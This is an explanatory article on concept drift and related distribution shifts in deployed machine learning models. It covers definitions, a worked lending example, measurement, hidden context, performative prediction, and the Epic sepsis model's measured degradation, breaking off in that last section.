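# Concept Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Systems and Its Consequences for Oversight

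## What concept drift is and how it differs from other changes in data

Concept drift is a change in the relationship between a machine learning model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. For example, a lender's model may use an application form to predict whether the applicant will repay. If workers in a once secure trade begin to default, the same form corresponds to a different outcome, and the predictions get worse even though nobody has changed the software. Similar changes affect spam filters, fraud detection, sales forecasts and medical devices. They occur over time, and also when an organisation uses a model in a new place or on a new group of people.

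Data can also change without concept drift. A lender may attract a different mix of applicants while each type of applicant repays as often as before. This change can lower a model's accuracy too, but for a different reason, and it calls for a different response.

### Models, training data and test scores

A trained model is a rule, worked out by a computer from past examples, for turning inputs into predictions. Each example pairs an input, written X, with an outcome, written Y, which machine learning researchers call the label. For a loan, X might be the details on the application form and Y whether the applicant repaid. Training searches for a rule whose predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The rule usually stays fixed after training, so most models reflect the world at the time they were made, as Webb, Hyde and colleagues wrote in *Characterizing Concept Drift*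 (2015).

The training examples are a sample from the training distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of inputs and outcomes. Statisticians call this a joint distribution and write it P(X,Y), where X is the inputs and Y is the outcome. For a lending model, one of these probabilities is the share of applicants who have a salaried job and repay.

To find out how good a model is, developers hold back some of the examples, run the model on them and count the correct predictions. The model's true accuracy is the sum of P(x,y) over all combinations in which the model, given x, predicts y. The held-back examples estimate that sum, often very precisely. A score of 80% on 10,000 examples, for instance, has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. But the estimate applies only to the distribution that the examples came from, and the same model can have a different accuracy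 under another distribution. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) note in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that the classical theory of machine learning assumes the same distribution in training, testing and use. Real applications often break that assumption, as Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues observed in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012). Any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use is called a distribution shift.

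### Origin of the term

The term "concept drift" dates from 1986. Schlimmer and Granger's *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (1986) described STAGGER, a program that learned categories such as "rain" and "no rain" from successive examples. Most earlier researchers had assumed that categories do not change. Schlimmer and Granger gave the examples of a fox that must revise its model of prey as the rabbit's coat turns brown in summer and loses its colour in winter, and of a volcanic eruption, after which the usual signs of rain may no longer predict it. They also recognised a difficulty that the field still faces, which is that a single wrong prediction may be noise, since even the best rule sometimes errs, or may be the first sign of drift. Their companion paper, *Beyond Incremental Processing* (1986), has "concept drift" in its subtitle.

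Ten years later, Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, connected drift with hidden context, a condition that affects the outcome but is missing from the model's inputs. In one of their examples, "mild weather" means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa. In a more technical example, a system learned to detect when a computer in a cluster was overloaded. Its inputs were only the lengths of the processor and disk queues, but the right answer also depended on the kind of work the machines were doing.

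### Definitions

Probability theory gives two ways of splitting the joint distribution into factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

The vertical bar means "given". P(X) is how common each input is, and P(Y|X) is the chance of each outcome for a given input. In the second split, P(Y) is how common each outcome is overall, and P(X|Y) is the make-up of the cases that share an outcome, for instance the mix of applicants among those who repaid. A predictive model is in effect an estimate of P(Y|X), or at least of which outcome is likeliest for each input. The main kinds of distribution shift follow from these factors:

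- Concept drift, in the strict sense, is a change in P(Y|X).
- Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Many authors call it virtual drift.
- Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. An older name is prior probability shift.

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the differences with a program that sorts property news into relevant and irrelevant articles for a reader who is looking for a flat. When the news site hires a new editor, the style of the articles changes but the reader still wants the same ones, which is covariate shift. When a crisis produces more articles about homes and fewer about holiday houses, relevant articles become more common, which is label shift. When the reader buys a home and starts looking for a holiday destination, the articles stay the same, but those about holiday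 houses become relevant and those about homes become irrelevant, which is concept drift.

The definitions overlap more than such examples suggest, because both splits describe the same joint distribution. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X), so a change in P(Y) with P(X|Y) held fixed will nearly always change P(Y|X) as well. Most label shift is therefore also concept drift, but anyone who knows P(X|Y) and the new P(Y) can calculate the new P(Y|X) without new examples. If the input completely determines the outcome, P(Y|X) can stay the same, and the assumptions of label shift and covariate shift can both hold, according to *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

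Most concept drift is not label shift. Webb and colleagues imagine a factory that makes two products in equal numbers, each with a defect rate of 10%. The factory then halves the first product's defect rate. The overall rate drops from 10% to 7.5%, so P(Y) has changed, but the first product's share of all defective goods has also dropped, from a half to a third. This means P(X|Y) has changed too, whereas label shift requires it to stay fixed. An engineer who knew only that defects had become rarer could not tell whether the cause was label shift or concept drift.

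Moreno-Torres and colleagues add a condition about causes. They reserve covariate shift for tasks in which the inputs cause the outcome, and they give the example of card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They reserve label shift for tasks in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Webb and colleagues object that in real tasks some inputs cause the outcome and others result from it, and that many learning methods use only the correlations. The objection seems right about the definitions, since the equations hold or fail regardless of causal direction. Causal direction is still useful for guessing which factor will stay the same. In a flu epidemic many more people have flu, but flu still causes much the same fever and cough, so a hospital has some reason to expect label shift.

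### A worked example

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into two equally common types, A and B. Type A applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, and type B applicants have a 30% chance. The lender's model approves every A and refuses every B. A decision counts as correct if an approved applicant repays or a refused one would have defaulted, so accuracy is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 80%. No rule based only on type is more accurate.

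An advertising campaign now brings in many more type B applicants, and type A falls to 20% of the total. Both types repay at the same rates as before, so this is covariate shift. Accuracy falls six points, to 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 74%, because more applicants are now of the type whose behaviour is harder to predict. The rule is still the best one available, and 90% of approved applicants still repay.

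Concept drift would occur if the mix were equal again but a slump in one industry cut type A's repayment rate to 40%. Accuracy would fall to 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 55%, and six in ten approved loans would go bad. This time the rule itself would be out of date, since refusing everybody would be correct 65% of the time. The applications would not have changed, so an employee who watched only the incoming forms would not notice the drift.

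In an example of label shift, the share of all applicants who repay falls from 60% to 30%, while type A still makes up three quarters of those who repay and one eighth of those who default. The model still approves 75% of repayers and refuses 87.5% of defaulters, so its accuracy is now 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.875 = 83.75%. This is up from 80%, because the model is correct more often about defaulters than about repayers and there are now more defaulters. But the lender is worse off. Approved applicants are now 31.25% of the total (22.5% who repay and 8.75% who default), so the default rate on the loans has nearly tripled, from 10% to 8.75 / 31.25 = 28%.

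| | At the start | Covariate shift | Concept drift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's share of applicants | 50% | 20% | 50% | 31.25% |
| Type A applicants who repay | 90% | 90% | 40% | 72% |
| Type B applicants who repay | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10.9% |
| All applicants who repay | 60% | 42% | 35% | 30% |
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 74% | 55% | 83.75% |
| Best accuracy that any rule based on type can reach | 80% | 74% | 65% | 83.75% |

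The last column also illustrates the overlap between the definitions. Both types' repayment rates have changed, so this label shift is concept drift in the strict sense.

Concept drift is not always harmful. If type B's repayment rate fell from 30% to 10% and everything else stayed the same, P(Y|X) would change, but accuracy would rise to 90%. If type A's rate fell only to 60%, accuracy would drop by 15 points, but approving type A would still be the best policy. Gama and colleagues therefore argue that, for prediction, only changes that affect the decision require a response. That holds for a lender who only approves or rejects loans, but a lender who uses the predicted chance of repayment itself, for instance to set an interest rate, would need new estimates in both cases.

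The example understates how much covariate shift can reduce accuracy, because with only two types of applicant the model can estimate each type's repayment rate exactly. Real models work with many inputs, and their estimates are poorest where training examples were scarce. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes a weather model that is trained on autumn data and then receives winter data. Even if the link between readings and weather is the same in both seasons, the model receives readings that were rare or absent in training, and its errors on them, which hardly affected its overall accuracy before, now reduce it a great deal.

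### Forms of drift in time

The definitions compare two distributions but don't specify how one changed into the other. Researchers commonly distinguish four patterns of change. In abrupt drift, the distribution switches from one state to the next, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. In incremental drift, it passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old state keeps returning for a while after the new one appears, as when the news reader who has moved on from homes to holiday houses still goes back to the old interest. These three examples come from Gama and colleagues. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns, as fashions do.

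Gradual and incremental drift are easy to confuse, and some authors do not separate them. Hinder and colleagues put the distinction clearly. In incremental drift the distribution itself moves smoothly, while in gradual drift each new case comes from either the old distribution or the new one, and the new one becomes more likely. Webb and colleagues call this second pattern probabilistic drift and give it a formula. If f is the probability that the new state applies at time t, and f climbs from 0 to 1, then

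P at time t = (1 − f) × P old + f × P new

They use "gradual" differently, for any drift in which the change over a short, fixed period stays below some limit. Under their definitions, a drift can be both probabilistic and incremental. For example, suppose the repayment rate for the lender's type A applicants is moving from 90% to 40%, and half of these applicants already live under the new conditions. The rate for the whole type is then 65%, which is also the halfway point of a smooth decline. The lender could not tell from monthly averages whether it was seeing this mixture or a smooth decline.

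Webb and colleagues call drift abrupt if the change from one stable state to another takes no longer than a limit the analyst sets for the task. A stock market crash, for example, would be abrupt, while a recession would not. They also describe blips, very short changes after which the old state returns. Their example is Cyber Monday, the day of online discounts after the American Thanksgiving. A model that adapts to that day's sales may be wrong for the rest of the week, and some designers have built systems to ignore blips. A blip is a run of cases that belong together, unlike an outlier, which is one odd case. Not everyone accepts the word "drift" for sudden changes. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) points out that most dictionaries define it as something slow, and Hinder and colleagues report that some authors use "concept drift" only for continuous change and call sudden change "concept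 shift".

Webb and colleagues treat the yearly cycle of a city's weather as a textbook case of recurring drift. *Learning from Data Streams* instead counts the cycle as part of the concept, because summers are hotter than winters every year. Specifying the model's inputs resolves much of this disagreement. If the month is an input, the chance of a hot day given the month can be the same every year, so P(Y|X) does not change. Without that input, the month becomes a hidden context, and the same weather appears as drift twice a year. In the general form given by Hinder and colleagues, concept drift in the strict sense exists when outcome and time are statistically dependent given the inputs, which means that knowing the date would help predict the outcome even for someone who already knows all the inputs.

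### Measuring drift

Words like "abrupt" and "severe" are vague, and Webb and colleagues set out to replace them with numbers. They start from a distance D(t,u) between the distributions at two times t and u. They leave the choice of distance open, but they prefer one that is never negative, is the same in both directions, and never makes a detour shorter than the direct way. From it they define:

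- magnitude, the distance between the start and the end of the drift: D(t,u);
- duration, the time that the drift takes: u − t;
- path length, the sum of all the small distances covered on the way from t to u, in the limit as the steps become ever shorter;
- rate, the speed of change at a given moment: the limit of n × D(t − 0.5/n, t + 0.5/n) as n grows. The average rate over a period is the path length divided by the duration.

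For their experiments they chose the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. One calculates it by multiplying the old and new probabilities of each combination of input and outcome, adding the square roots of these products, subtracting the sum from 1 and taking the square root of the result. In the lender's concept drift, the probabilities of the four combinations of type and outcome changed from 0.45, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.35 to 0.20, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.35, which gives a magnitude of 0.28.

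Path length includes changes that later reverse, which magnitude can miss. Suppose that type A's repayment rate falls to 40% in spring and is back at 90% by the end of the year. Comparing one January with the next gives a magnitude of zero. The path length for the year is at least 0.56 because it includes both the fall and the recovery, and in between the lender approved many bad loans. How often someone measures therefore affects what they find. Hinder and colleagues note that frequency also matters to the definition of drift, since two samples from the same source over the same period, taken at different frequencies, can differ in whether they contain any drift.

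The same distance can also measure drift in just one part of the distribution, such as P(X) or P(Y|X), or for a single input. In *Understanding Concept Drift*, Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017) developed this into charts of the size of drift over time, which they call concept drift maps. One chart shows the drift in two price variables, first separately and then jointly.

### Disagreement over the term

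Many computer scientists use "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y). Gama and colleagues define it that way and call a change in P(Y|X) "real" concept drift. Webb and colleagues equate the concept itself with the joint distribution. In *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), Lu, Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the narrower usage distinguishes the topics clearly, but chose the broad definition because a growing number of publications used it. In research on data streams, where examples arrive continuously, the broad sense was already the common one when *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) appeared, and Khan and Sadaoui still use it in 2026.

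Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardize the terminology in 2012. They found the same basic idea under names such as "changing environments", "contrast mining" and "fracture points", and called the inconsistency "a disservice to the field". They proposed "dataset shift" as the term for the whole family of changes and "concept shift" for one type within it. Their "concept shift" is narrower than strict concept drift because, in tasks where the inputs cause the outcome, it also requires P(X) to stay fixed. Researchers have nonetheless continued to add new terms and types, according to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022).

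A reader therefore cannot rely on the names. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "prior probability shift" to mean a change in P(Y), while Webb and colleagues list it as another name for a change in P(Y|X). Moreno-Torres and colleagues also collected published definitions of covariate shift, several of which require P(Y|X) to stay the same and one of which requires it to change. *Learning from Data Streams* defines real drift as a change in P(X|Y) rather than P(Y|X). By that definition, the lender's covariate shift would count as real drift, because type A's share of the people who repay falls from 75% to 43%, but the label shift would not.

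These kinds of change are hard to tell apart, even for people who are trying to. In one illustration of covariate shift, Moreno-Torres and colleagues show two classes, each with its own bell curve along a single input. One curve slides towards the other, and the best dividing line between the classes moves with it. They state that P(Y|X) is unchanged. But if the curves are the distributions of the two classes, sliding one of them changes the probability of each class at a given input, so the example shows concept drift.

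There is a reasonable case for using the term broadly. Lu and colleagues write that changes in inputs and changes in the relation occur together in many real applications, though Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought the combination was rarer than either change alone. Few studies have shown which kinds of drift occur in practice, as *Learning from Data Streams* notes, so there is little evidence to settle the disagreement. A broad term also draws attention to changes in P(X). Webb and colleagues cite the argument that when some type of case becomes more frequent, accuracy on that type matters more, even if the old rule for it still holds. Someone who only wants to know whether to investigate a system also has little need to identify the kind of change first.

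People outside computer science merge these terms even further. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, says in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and infrastructure are all "commonly referred to as data drift (or concept drift, or model drift)", though these are different things. A shift toward older patients changes P(X) and may change nothing else. A change in clinical practice, such as a new treatment that prevents a complication, can change the outcome for patients whose records look the same as before, which is concept drift. The term "model drift" is also misleading because it suggests that the model has changed, when often it has not.

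Merging real and virtual drift makes it harder, first of all, to choose a remedy. Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2021), in *Tackling virtual and real concept drifts*, warn that strategies for real drift may suit virtual drift badly, because virtual drift does not move the true boundaries between the classes. A common strategy is to discard old examples and retrain on recent ones. This makes sense for the lender after the slump, because the old examples of type A are misleading and a new rule would recover ten of the 25 lost points. After the advertising campaign, retraining would recover nothing. The old examples are still true, and discarding them would leave the lender with fewer examples of type A and so a less certain estimate for the people it approves. To do better, the lender would have to ask applicants for more information.

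A single figure for "drift" is not much help either, because shifts of similar size can have very different effects. Measured by the Hellinger distance between the joint distributions, the lender's covariate shift has a magnitude of 0.23, the concept drift 0.28 and the label shift 0.22, so all three would look roughly equal on a dashboard. Under the covariate shift, accuracy fell by six points and the approved loans were as sound as before. Under the concept drift, accuracy fell by 25 points and most of the approved loans failed. Under the label shift, accuracy rose by almost four points while the default rate on approved loans went from 10% to 28%.

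## How drift arises over time and in new contexts

Concept drift usually begins with a change in what Widmer and Kubat called the hidden context, such as the local economy, a hospital's practices, the software in a scanner, or the decisions people make because of the model.

### Hidden context

Suppose a lender can work in two towns. In Northtown the main employer is sound, and applicants with steady jobs have a 90% chance of repaying. In Southtown the main employer is closing, and applicants whose forms look just the same have a 40% chance. The form has no question about the town. By the rules of probability, the chance of repayment for a given form is

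P(y|x) = Σz P(y|x,z) P(z|x)

Here x is the form, y is the outcome and z is the hidden context, which is the town. P(y|x,z) is the chance of repayment for that form in a given town, and P(z|x) is the share of such forms that come from that town. The sum runs over the towns.

If all the steady earners who apply live in Northtown, their repayment rate is 1 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.40, or 90%, and a model trained on their loans will approve people like them. If the lender then takes the model to Southtown, the rate becomes 0 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.40, or 40%, and the same application form now indicates a probable default. This is concept drift, even though the repayment rate within each town hasn't changed. A partial move has a similar effect. If Southtown's share of the steady earners grows from 10% to 60%, the overall rate falls from 85% to 60%. The formula also covers change over time. If Northtown's employer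 starts to close, the shares stay the same but the 0.90 drops.

If the form did ask for the town, the town would be part of x. The chance of repayment given the form would then be the same before and after the move, and only the mix of forms would differ, which is covariate shift. Whether a change counts as concept drift therefore depends partly on what the developer recorded. Recording the town would help the model only if the training data included loans from both towns. Asking whether the applicant's employer is cutting jobs might be more useful, because the answer would also help predict repayment in a third town.

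Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, produced the same effect with US census data. They trained a model in West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job, and left education out of the inputs. The model was right for 70% of people in West Virginia but only 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. When they added education and retrained the model, still only on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. They had removed education on purpose, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is. The result also suggests adding a question as a remedy, which can cost less than collecting enough outcomes in every new state.

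A hidden variable can do more damage if it affects the inputs as well as the outcome. According to *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), one change in such a variable can produce covariate shift, label shift and concept drift at once. The paper also shows that a model can learn a backwards relation. In its simulation, the outcome rises with the input in every setting, but settings with higher inputs have lower outcomes overall, so a model fitted to the pooled data learns that the outcome falls as the input rises. Adding an input that carried information about the hidden variable improved predictions in new settings.

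### Inputs outside the training range

Some inputs are unlike anything in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate. Cai and colleagues trained another employment model only on people aged 25 or under, as might happen if someone collected data near a college. Most people that age are still in school, which makes their employment easy to predict. The model was 66% accurate on the general population, while a model trained on more examples from all ages reached 73%. In a milder version, the training data included too few older people. Giving their examples more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data. Reweighting could not have helped in the extreme version because the training data included no older people.

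It is hard to say whether such a failure is concept drift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the training distribution does not determine P(Y|X) for inputs that never occur in it, because calculating that probability would require dividing by the probability of the input, which is zero. Any comparison with the new P(Y|X) is therefore arbitrary, as is any measurement of concept drift based on it. Older people may have been finding work at the same rates all along, but a dataset of students cannot be used to confirm this.

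Extrapolation sometimes succeeds. Weather forecasting is a good test because record-breaking heat is by definition outside the local record. *Beyond the record* (2026) explains that physics-based forecasts solve equations of atmospheric motion, which don't change when a record is broken, whereas AI models learn from a few decades of past weather. An earlier global assessment concluded that AI weather models were structurally limited in predicting unprecedented conditions, but it examined forecasts that give a single value. A fairer test is whether a forecast gives a record a meaningful probability, even if its average stays within the historical range.

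AI models have done well on that test. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that sets of AI forecasts missed fewer heat records than the physics-based set from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and predicted the records' intensity more accurately. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) studied 178 tropical cyclones and found that the operational AI models' advantage over the European Centre's forecasts was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. One likely reason is that the same physics applies on record days as on ordinary ones, so a relation learned from ordinary days may still hold. We have no similar reason to expect 50-year-olds to find work the way students do.

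### Local habits

An input may predict the outcome only because of how people in one place behave. Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that doctors order a certain blood test mainly when they suspect it. They order the test for 80 of the patients with sepsis and 45 of the others. Of the 125 patients with an order, 64% have sepsis, so the order itself is a strong predictor. Another hospital has the same rate of sepsis but orders the test for everybody, so only 10% of its patients with an order have sepsis. A model that learned to rely on the order at the first hospital would raise far too many alarms at the second.

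*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case in which severely ill patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of severe and mild cases changes, the recovery rate among treated patients changes too, even if the treatment works as well as before for each kind of patient. The paper calls this confounder drift. Without records of severity, the data alone cannot show that the treatment's effect has stayed the same.

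A well-known example from image recognition is a classifier that learned to recognise cows partly from the green pasture behind them and may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Whether this is concept drift under the strict definition, a change in P(Y|X), depends on what X is. If X is the whole image, P(Y|X) is the same, because a photo of a cow on a beach is still a photo of a cow, and the model has extrapolated badly, but if X is only the colour of the background, P(Y|X) has changed.

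The choice between these descriptions matters in practice because engineers who try to remove one kind of shift sometimes create the other. Cai and colleagues examined a training method called DANN on satellite images of land use. DANN pushes a model to use internal features that look alike in old and new images. It reduced the loss from changes in the features, but the relation between features and land use then differed more between old and new images. The model was no more accurate on the new images than one trained normally.

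The evidence is against a general rule of using only inputs that cause the outcome, a precaution meant to exclude the effects of local habits. Reddy and colleagues cite a comparison on 16 real datasets in which models that used every available input outperformed models restricted to causes, both on familiar data and in new settings. They attribute this to the information that the other inputs carry about hidden variables. A test order, for instance, may reflect something that the doctor noticed but no database records. Leaving out test orders makes the model less dependent on one hospital's habits, but it also removes that information.

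### Instruments, codes and definitions

A change in equipment can also change the inputs. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a case collected by an expert group that the UK's medicines regulator convened. After a software update to mammography equipment slightly altered the images, the AI system that read them, which had not changed, marked three times the share of women for further examination. The remedy was to recalibrate the system's decision threshold for the new software.

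Rotalinti and colleagues class this as covariate drift because the distribution of the images changed. Such a change can also be concept drift. Suppose the hidden context is the state of a thermometer, which begins to read one degree too high. A reading of 38.5 °C used to come from a patient with a fever but now comes from one at 37.5 °C, so a patient with that reading is less likely to have an infection than before.

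Drift can arise when a change to one program in a system alters the data that another program receives. In *Developing AI Products Part 5*, a letter to engineers, Andrew Ng describes a building site where one program finds the people in a video and another checks whether each of them is wearing a hard hat. If engineers install a better program for finding people, the hat checker starts to receive different pictures and may get worse, which can make the whole system less accurate.

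Drift can arise when people redefine the outcome, even if the world and the instruments stay the same. Doctors may revise the blood-sugar threshold for diagnosing a disease, or a hospital may replace the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases with the tenth, which defines some diseases differently. Rotalinti and colleagues also report that models trained with one institution's definition of sepsis performed poorly in hospitals that used another. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists job titles and the criteria for mental illness as other categories whose meaning changes.

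Ng separates changing requirements from concept drift because they often come from a decision about the product and not from a change in the world. In Ng's building site example, the system first had to raise an alarm when a worker had been in a dangerous area without a hat for more than five seconds, and later for more than three. For a worker who stays four seconds, the right answer changed although the video is the same, which fits the strict definition of concept drift. The separation is still useful in practice because someone knows the date and content of the new rule, and staff can relabel the old videos, if they still exist, and keep using them. Relabelling old loans after a slump would not show how people would repay today.

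Rotalinti and colleagues also count a change in the model's alarm threshold as concept drift. This does not fit the strict definition, because a new threshold changes the model's output but not P(Y|X).

### People who adapt to the model

People who know or guess what a model rewards may change their behaviour. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, model this for a bank that scores applicants for risk. Each applicant wants a lower risk score, but changing the details on the application costs effort, and the cost grows with the square of the change. If θ is the weight that the model gives to some detail x, the applicant chooses the new value x′ that minimises

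θx′ + (x′ − x)² / 2ε

Setting the derivative to zero gives x′ = x − εθ. Applicants change a detail more when its weight θ is larger or when it is easier to change, meaning ε is larger. For example, if each open credit line adds 0.5 to the risk score and ε is 2, every applicant closes one line.

Perdomo and colleagues assume, as is usual in this research, that such changes don't affect whether the person repays. An applicant who goes from three credit lines to two is then exactly as risky as before, so P(Y|X) changes and the bank underestimates the risk. If applicants instead became more reliable by paying off debts, the repayment rate for people with two credit lines might not change, and the bank would face only covariate shift.

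### Predictions that change outcomes

A model can also influence the outcome it predicts. If a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because a model predicts default, the high rate makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions performative. They mention traffic forecasts that change which roads people take, and crime forecasts used to send police to places where their presence may deter crime.

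The formal idea is to replace the fixed data distribution with one that depends on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using that model. The performative risk of a model is its average loss, or error, on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z = (X, Y) comes from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model brings about, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model can have one property without the other. The following example shows this for a bank, using the formulas from Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin.

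Suppose that when everyone pays the same interest, 70% of safe-looking applicants and 30% of risky-looking ones repay. Let x be +1 for safe-looking applicants and −1 for risky-looking ones, so the chance of repayment is 0.5 + 0.2x. The model predicts 0.5 + θx, and training gives θ = 0.2. The bank then uses these predictions to set interest rates, which changes the chance of repayment to 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx. The repayment rates become 74% and 26%, so the model is already out of date. Retraining gives θ = 0.24, which moves the repayment rates again, to 74.8% and 25.2%. Each retraining sets θ to 0.2 plus a fifth of its previous value, so θ converges to 0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25. The model then predicts repayment rates of 75% and 25%, which match the actual rates.

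The stable model's predictions match the actual default rates exactly, yet five more in every hundred risky-looking borrowers default than would if everyone paid the same interest. Accurate predictions therefore do not prove that a model is harmless. The optimal model, which has the lowest average squared error, is even harsher on risky-looking borrowers. At θ = 0.2 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.33, it predicts that 83% of them and 17% of safe-looking borrowers will default, while the actual rates are about 77% and 23%. Its predictions are less accurate as probabilities than the stable model's, but its error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the extreme scores push borrowers towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

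Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data do not react too strongly to the model. The strength of this reaction, ε, is the largest distance the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model's parameters. Retraining is certain to converge if ε is less than γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum and β measures how fast its slope can change. If the reaction is stronger, retraining may never settle. For example, suppose a traffic service forecasts the chance of a jam on a bridge as a number from 0 to 1. Drivers all avoid the bridge if the forecast is at least one half, so there is no jam. If the forecast is lower, they all use the bridge and cause one. A service that retrains on the latest outcome will alternate between forecasts of 1 and 0 indefinitely.

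*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) contains examples in which stable models are arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. In one of them, retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk, even though ε is below γ/β. Other papers extended the conditions for stability. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) studies retraining for neural networks when the distribution depends on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any method that learns continuously converges to stability if its average disadvantage against the best fixed model shrinks to zero. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes ways to slow retraining so that the model does not change too much between rounds. It also warns that some methods for reaching stability may increase bias, and describes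 a variant intended to protect under-represented groups.

The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the theory of performative prediction assumes people's reactions vary smoothly and doesn't need a detailed account of their goals, whereas other work on strategic behaviour starts from those goals. The theory also assumes that the same model would produce the same data whenever it was used. But lenders also face economic slumps unrelated to their models, and Perdomo and colleagues accept that concept drift is the more general phenomenon. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) accordingly treats performative effects as one kind of drift, to be distinguished from other kinds in a stream of data.

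Several of these effects can occur together in medicine. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that when a sepsis model raises an alarm, early treatment may change the patient's condition, the tests that doctors order, and the link between the measurements and the diagnosis. If the treatment prevents sepsis, the hospital's records will show a patient who had the warning signs but did not develop the disease. A model retrained on such records could learn that the warning signs are harmless. The treatment is the hidden context here, and a developer who records it has a chance of separating its effect from that of the warning signs.

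### Whether a change of place is drift

The two-town example treats a move to a new place as concept drift, but some researchers would disagree. *Learning from Data Streams* defines concept drift as an unforeseeable change over time and uses "dataset shift" for a difference between training and testing data. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses "concept shift" for any difference in P(Y|X) between two settings and "concept drift" only when P(Y|X) depends on time. Lu and colleagues also define drift as a change over time.

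Other work supports a broader view of drift that includes differences between places. Widmer and Kubat's first example of hidden context was that "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and in Central Africa, and Rotalinti and colleagues write of deviation "over time or space". Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025) formalize this view in *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*. They index the distributions by an abstract "time", which can stand for a date, a location or a piece of equipment, and say that drift exists if the distributions differ between values of this index.

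The broad view is more convincing mathematically, because P(Y|X) can be compared between two towns in the same way as between two years. A move is also a change over time for the lender, since its forms come from a different distribution from the day it switches to Southtown. But a move is drift in the strict sense only if P(Y|X) differs between the places, and a different mix of applicants is not enough.

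The two cases are still worth distinguishing. Rate and path length, two of the measures that Webb and colleagues defined, require an order. Towns have no natural order, so only the magnitude of drift applies to a move. The causal part of Komnick and colleagues' method assumes that nothing influences the index. This is reasonable for dates but often false for places, since people may leave Southtown because its employer is closing.

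The right response can differ too. After a slump in Northtown, the lender may be better off no longer training on its old loans there. If the lender instead moves to Southtown, those loans are still a good guide to Northtown, and a lender active in both towns could keep a separate model for each. The lender also chooses when to move, so it can first test the model on Southtown loans that have already been repaid or defaulted on.

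## How much deployed models have degraded

Hospitals are a good place to measure how models degrade because they keep dated records of model inputs and patient outcomes. Studies there have found everything from no loss to a serious decline within two years. Few establish concept drift as the cause, since a different mix of patients, a late laboratory result or a flaw present from the start can also lower performance scores.

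Most of these studies report discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is a model's ability to rank people by risk, and it is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

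Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risks. For example, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome. Researchers summarise calibration with a slope, ideally 1, and an intercept, ideally 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. The intercept is negative when predictions are too high on average and positive when they are too low. If a fault doubled every predicted risk, the AUROC would not change, because the patients would keep their order. But a doctor who treats everyone above 10% would treat too many people.

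### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case is a sepsis warning model that Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, released in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

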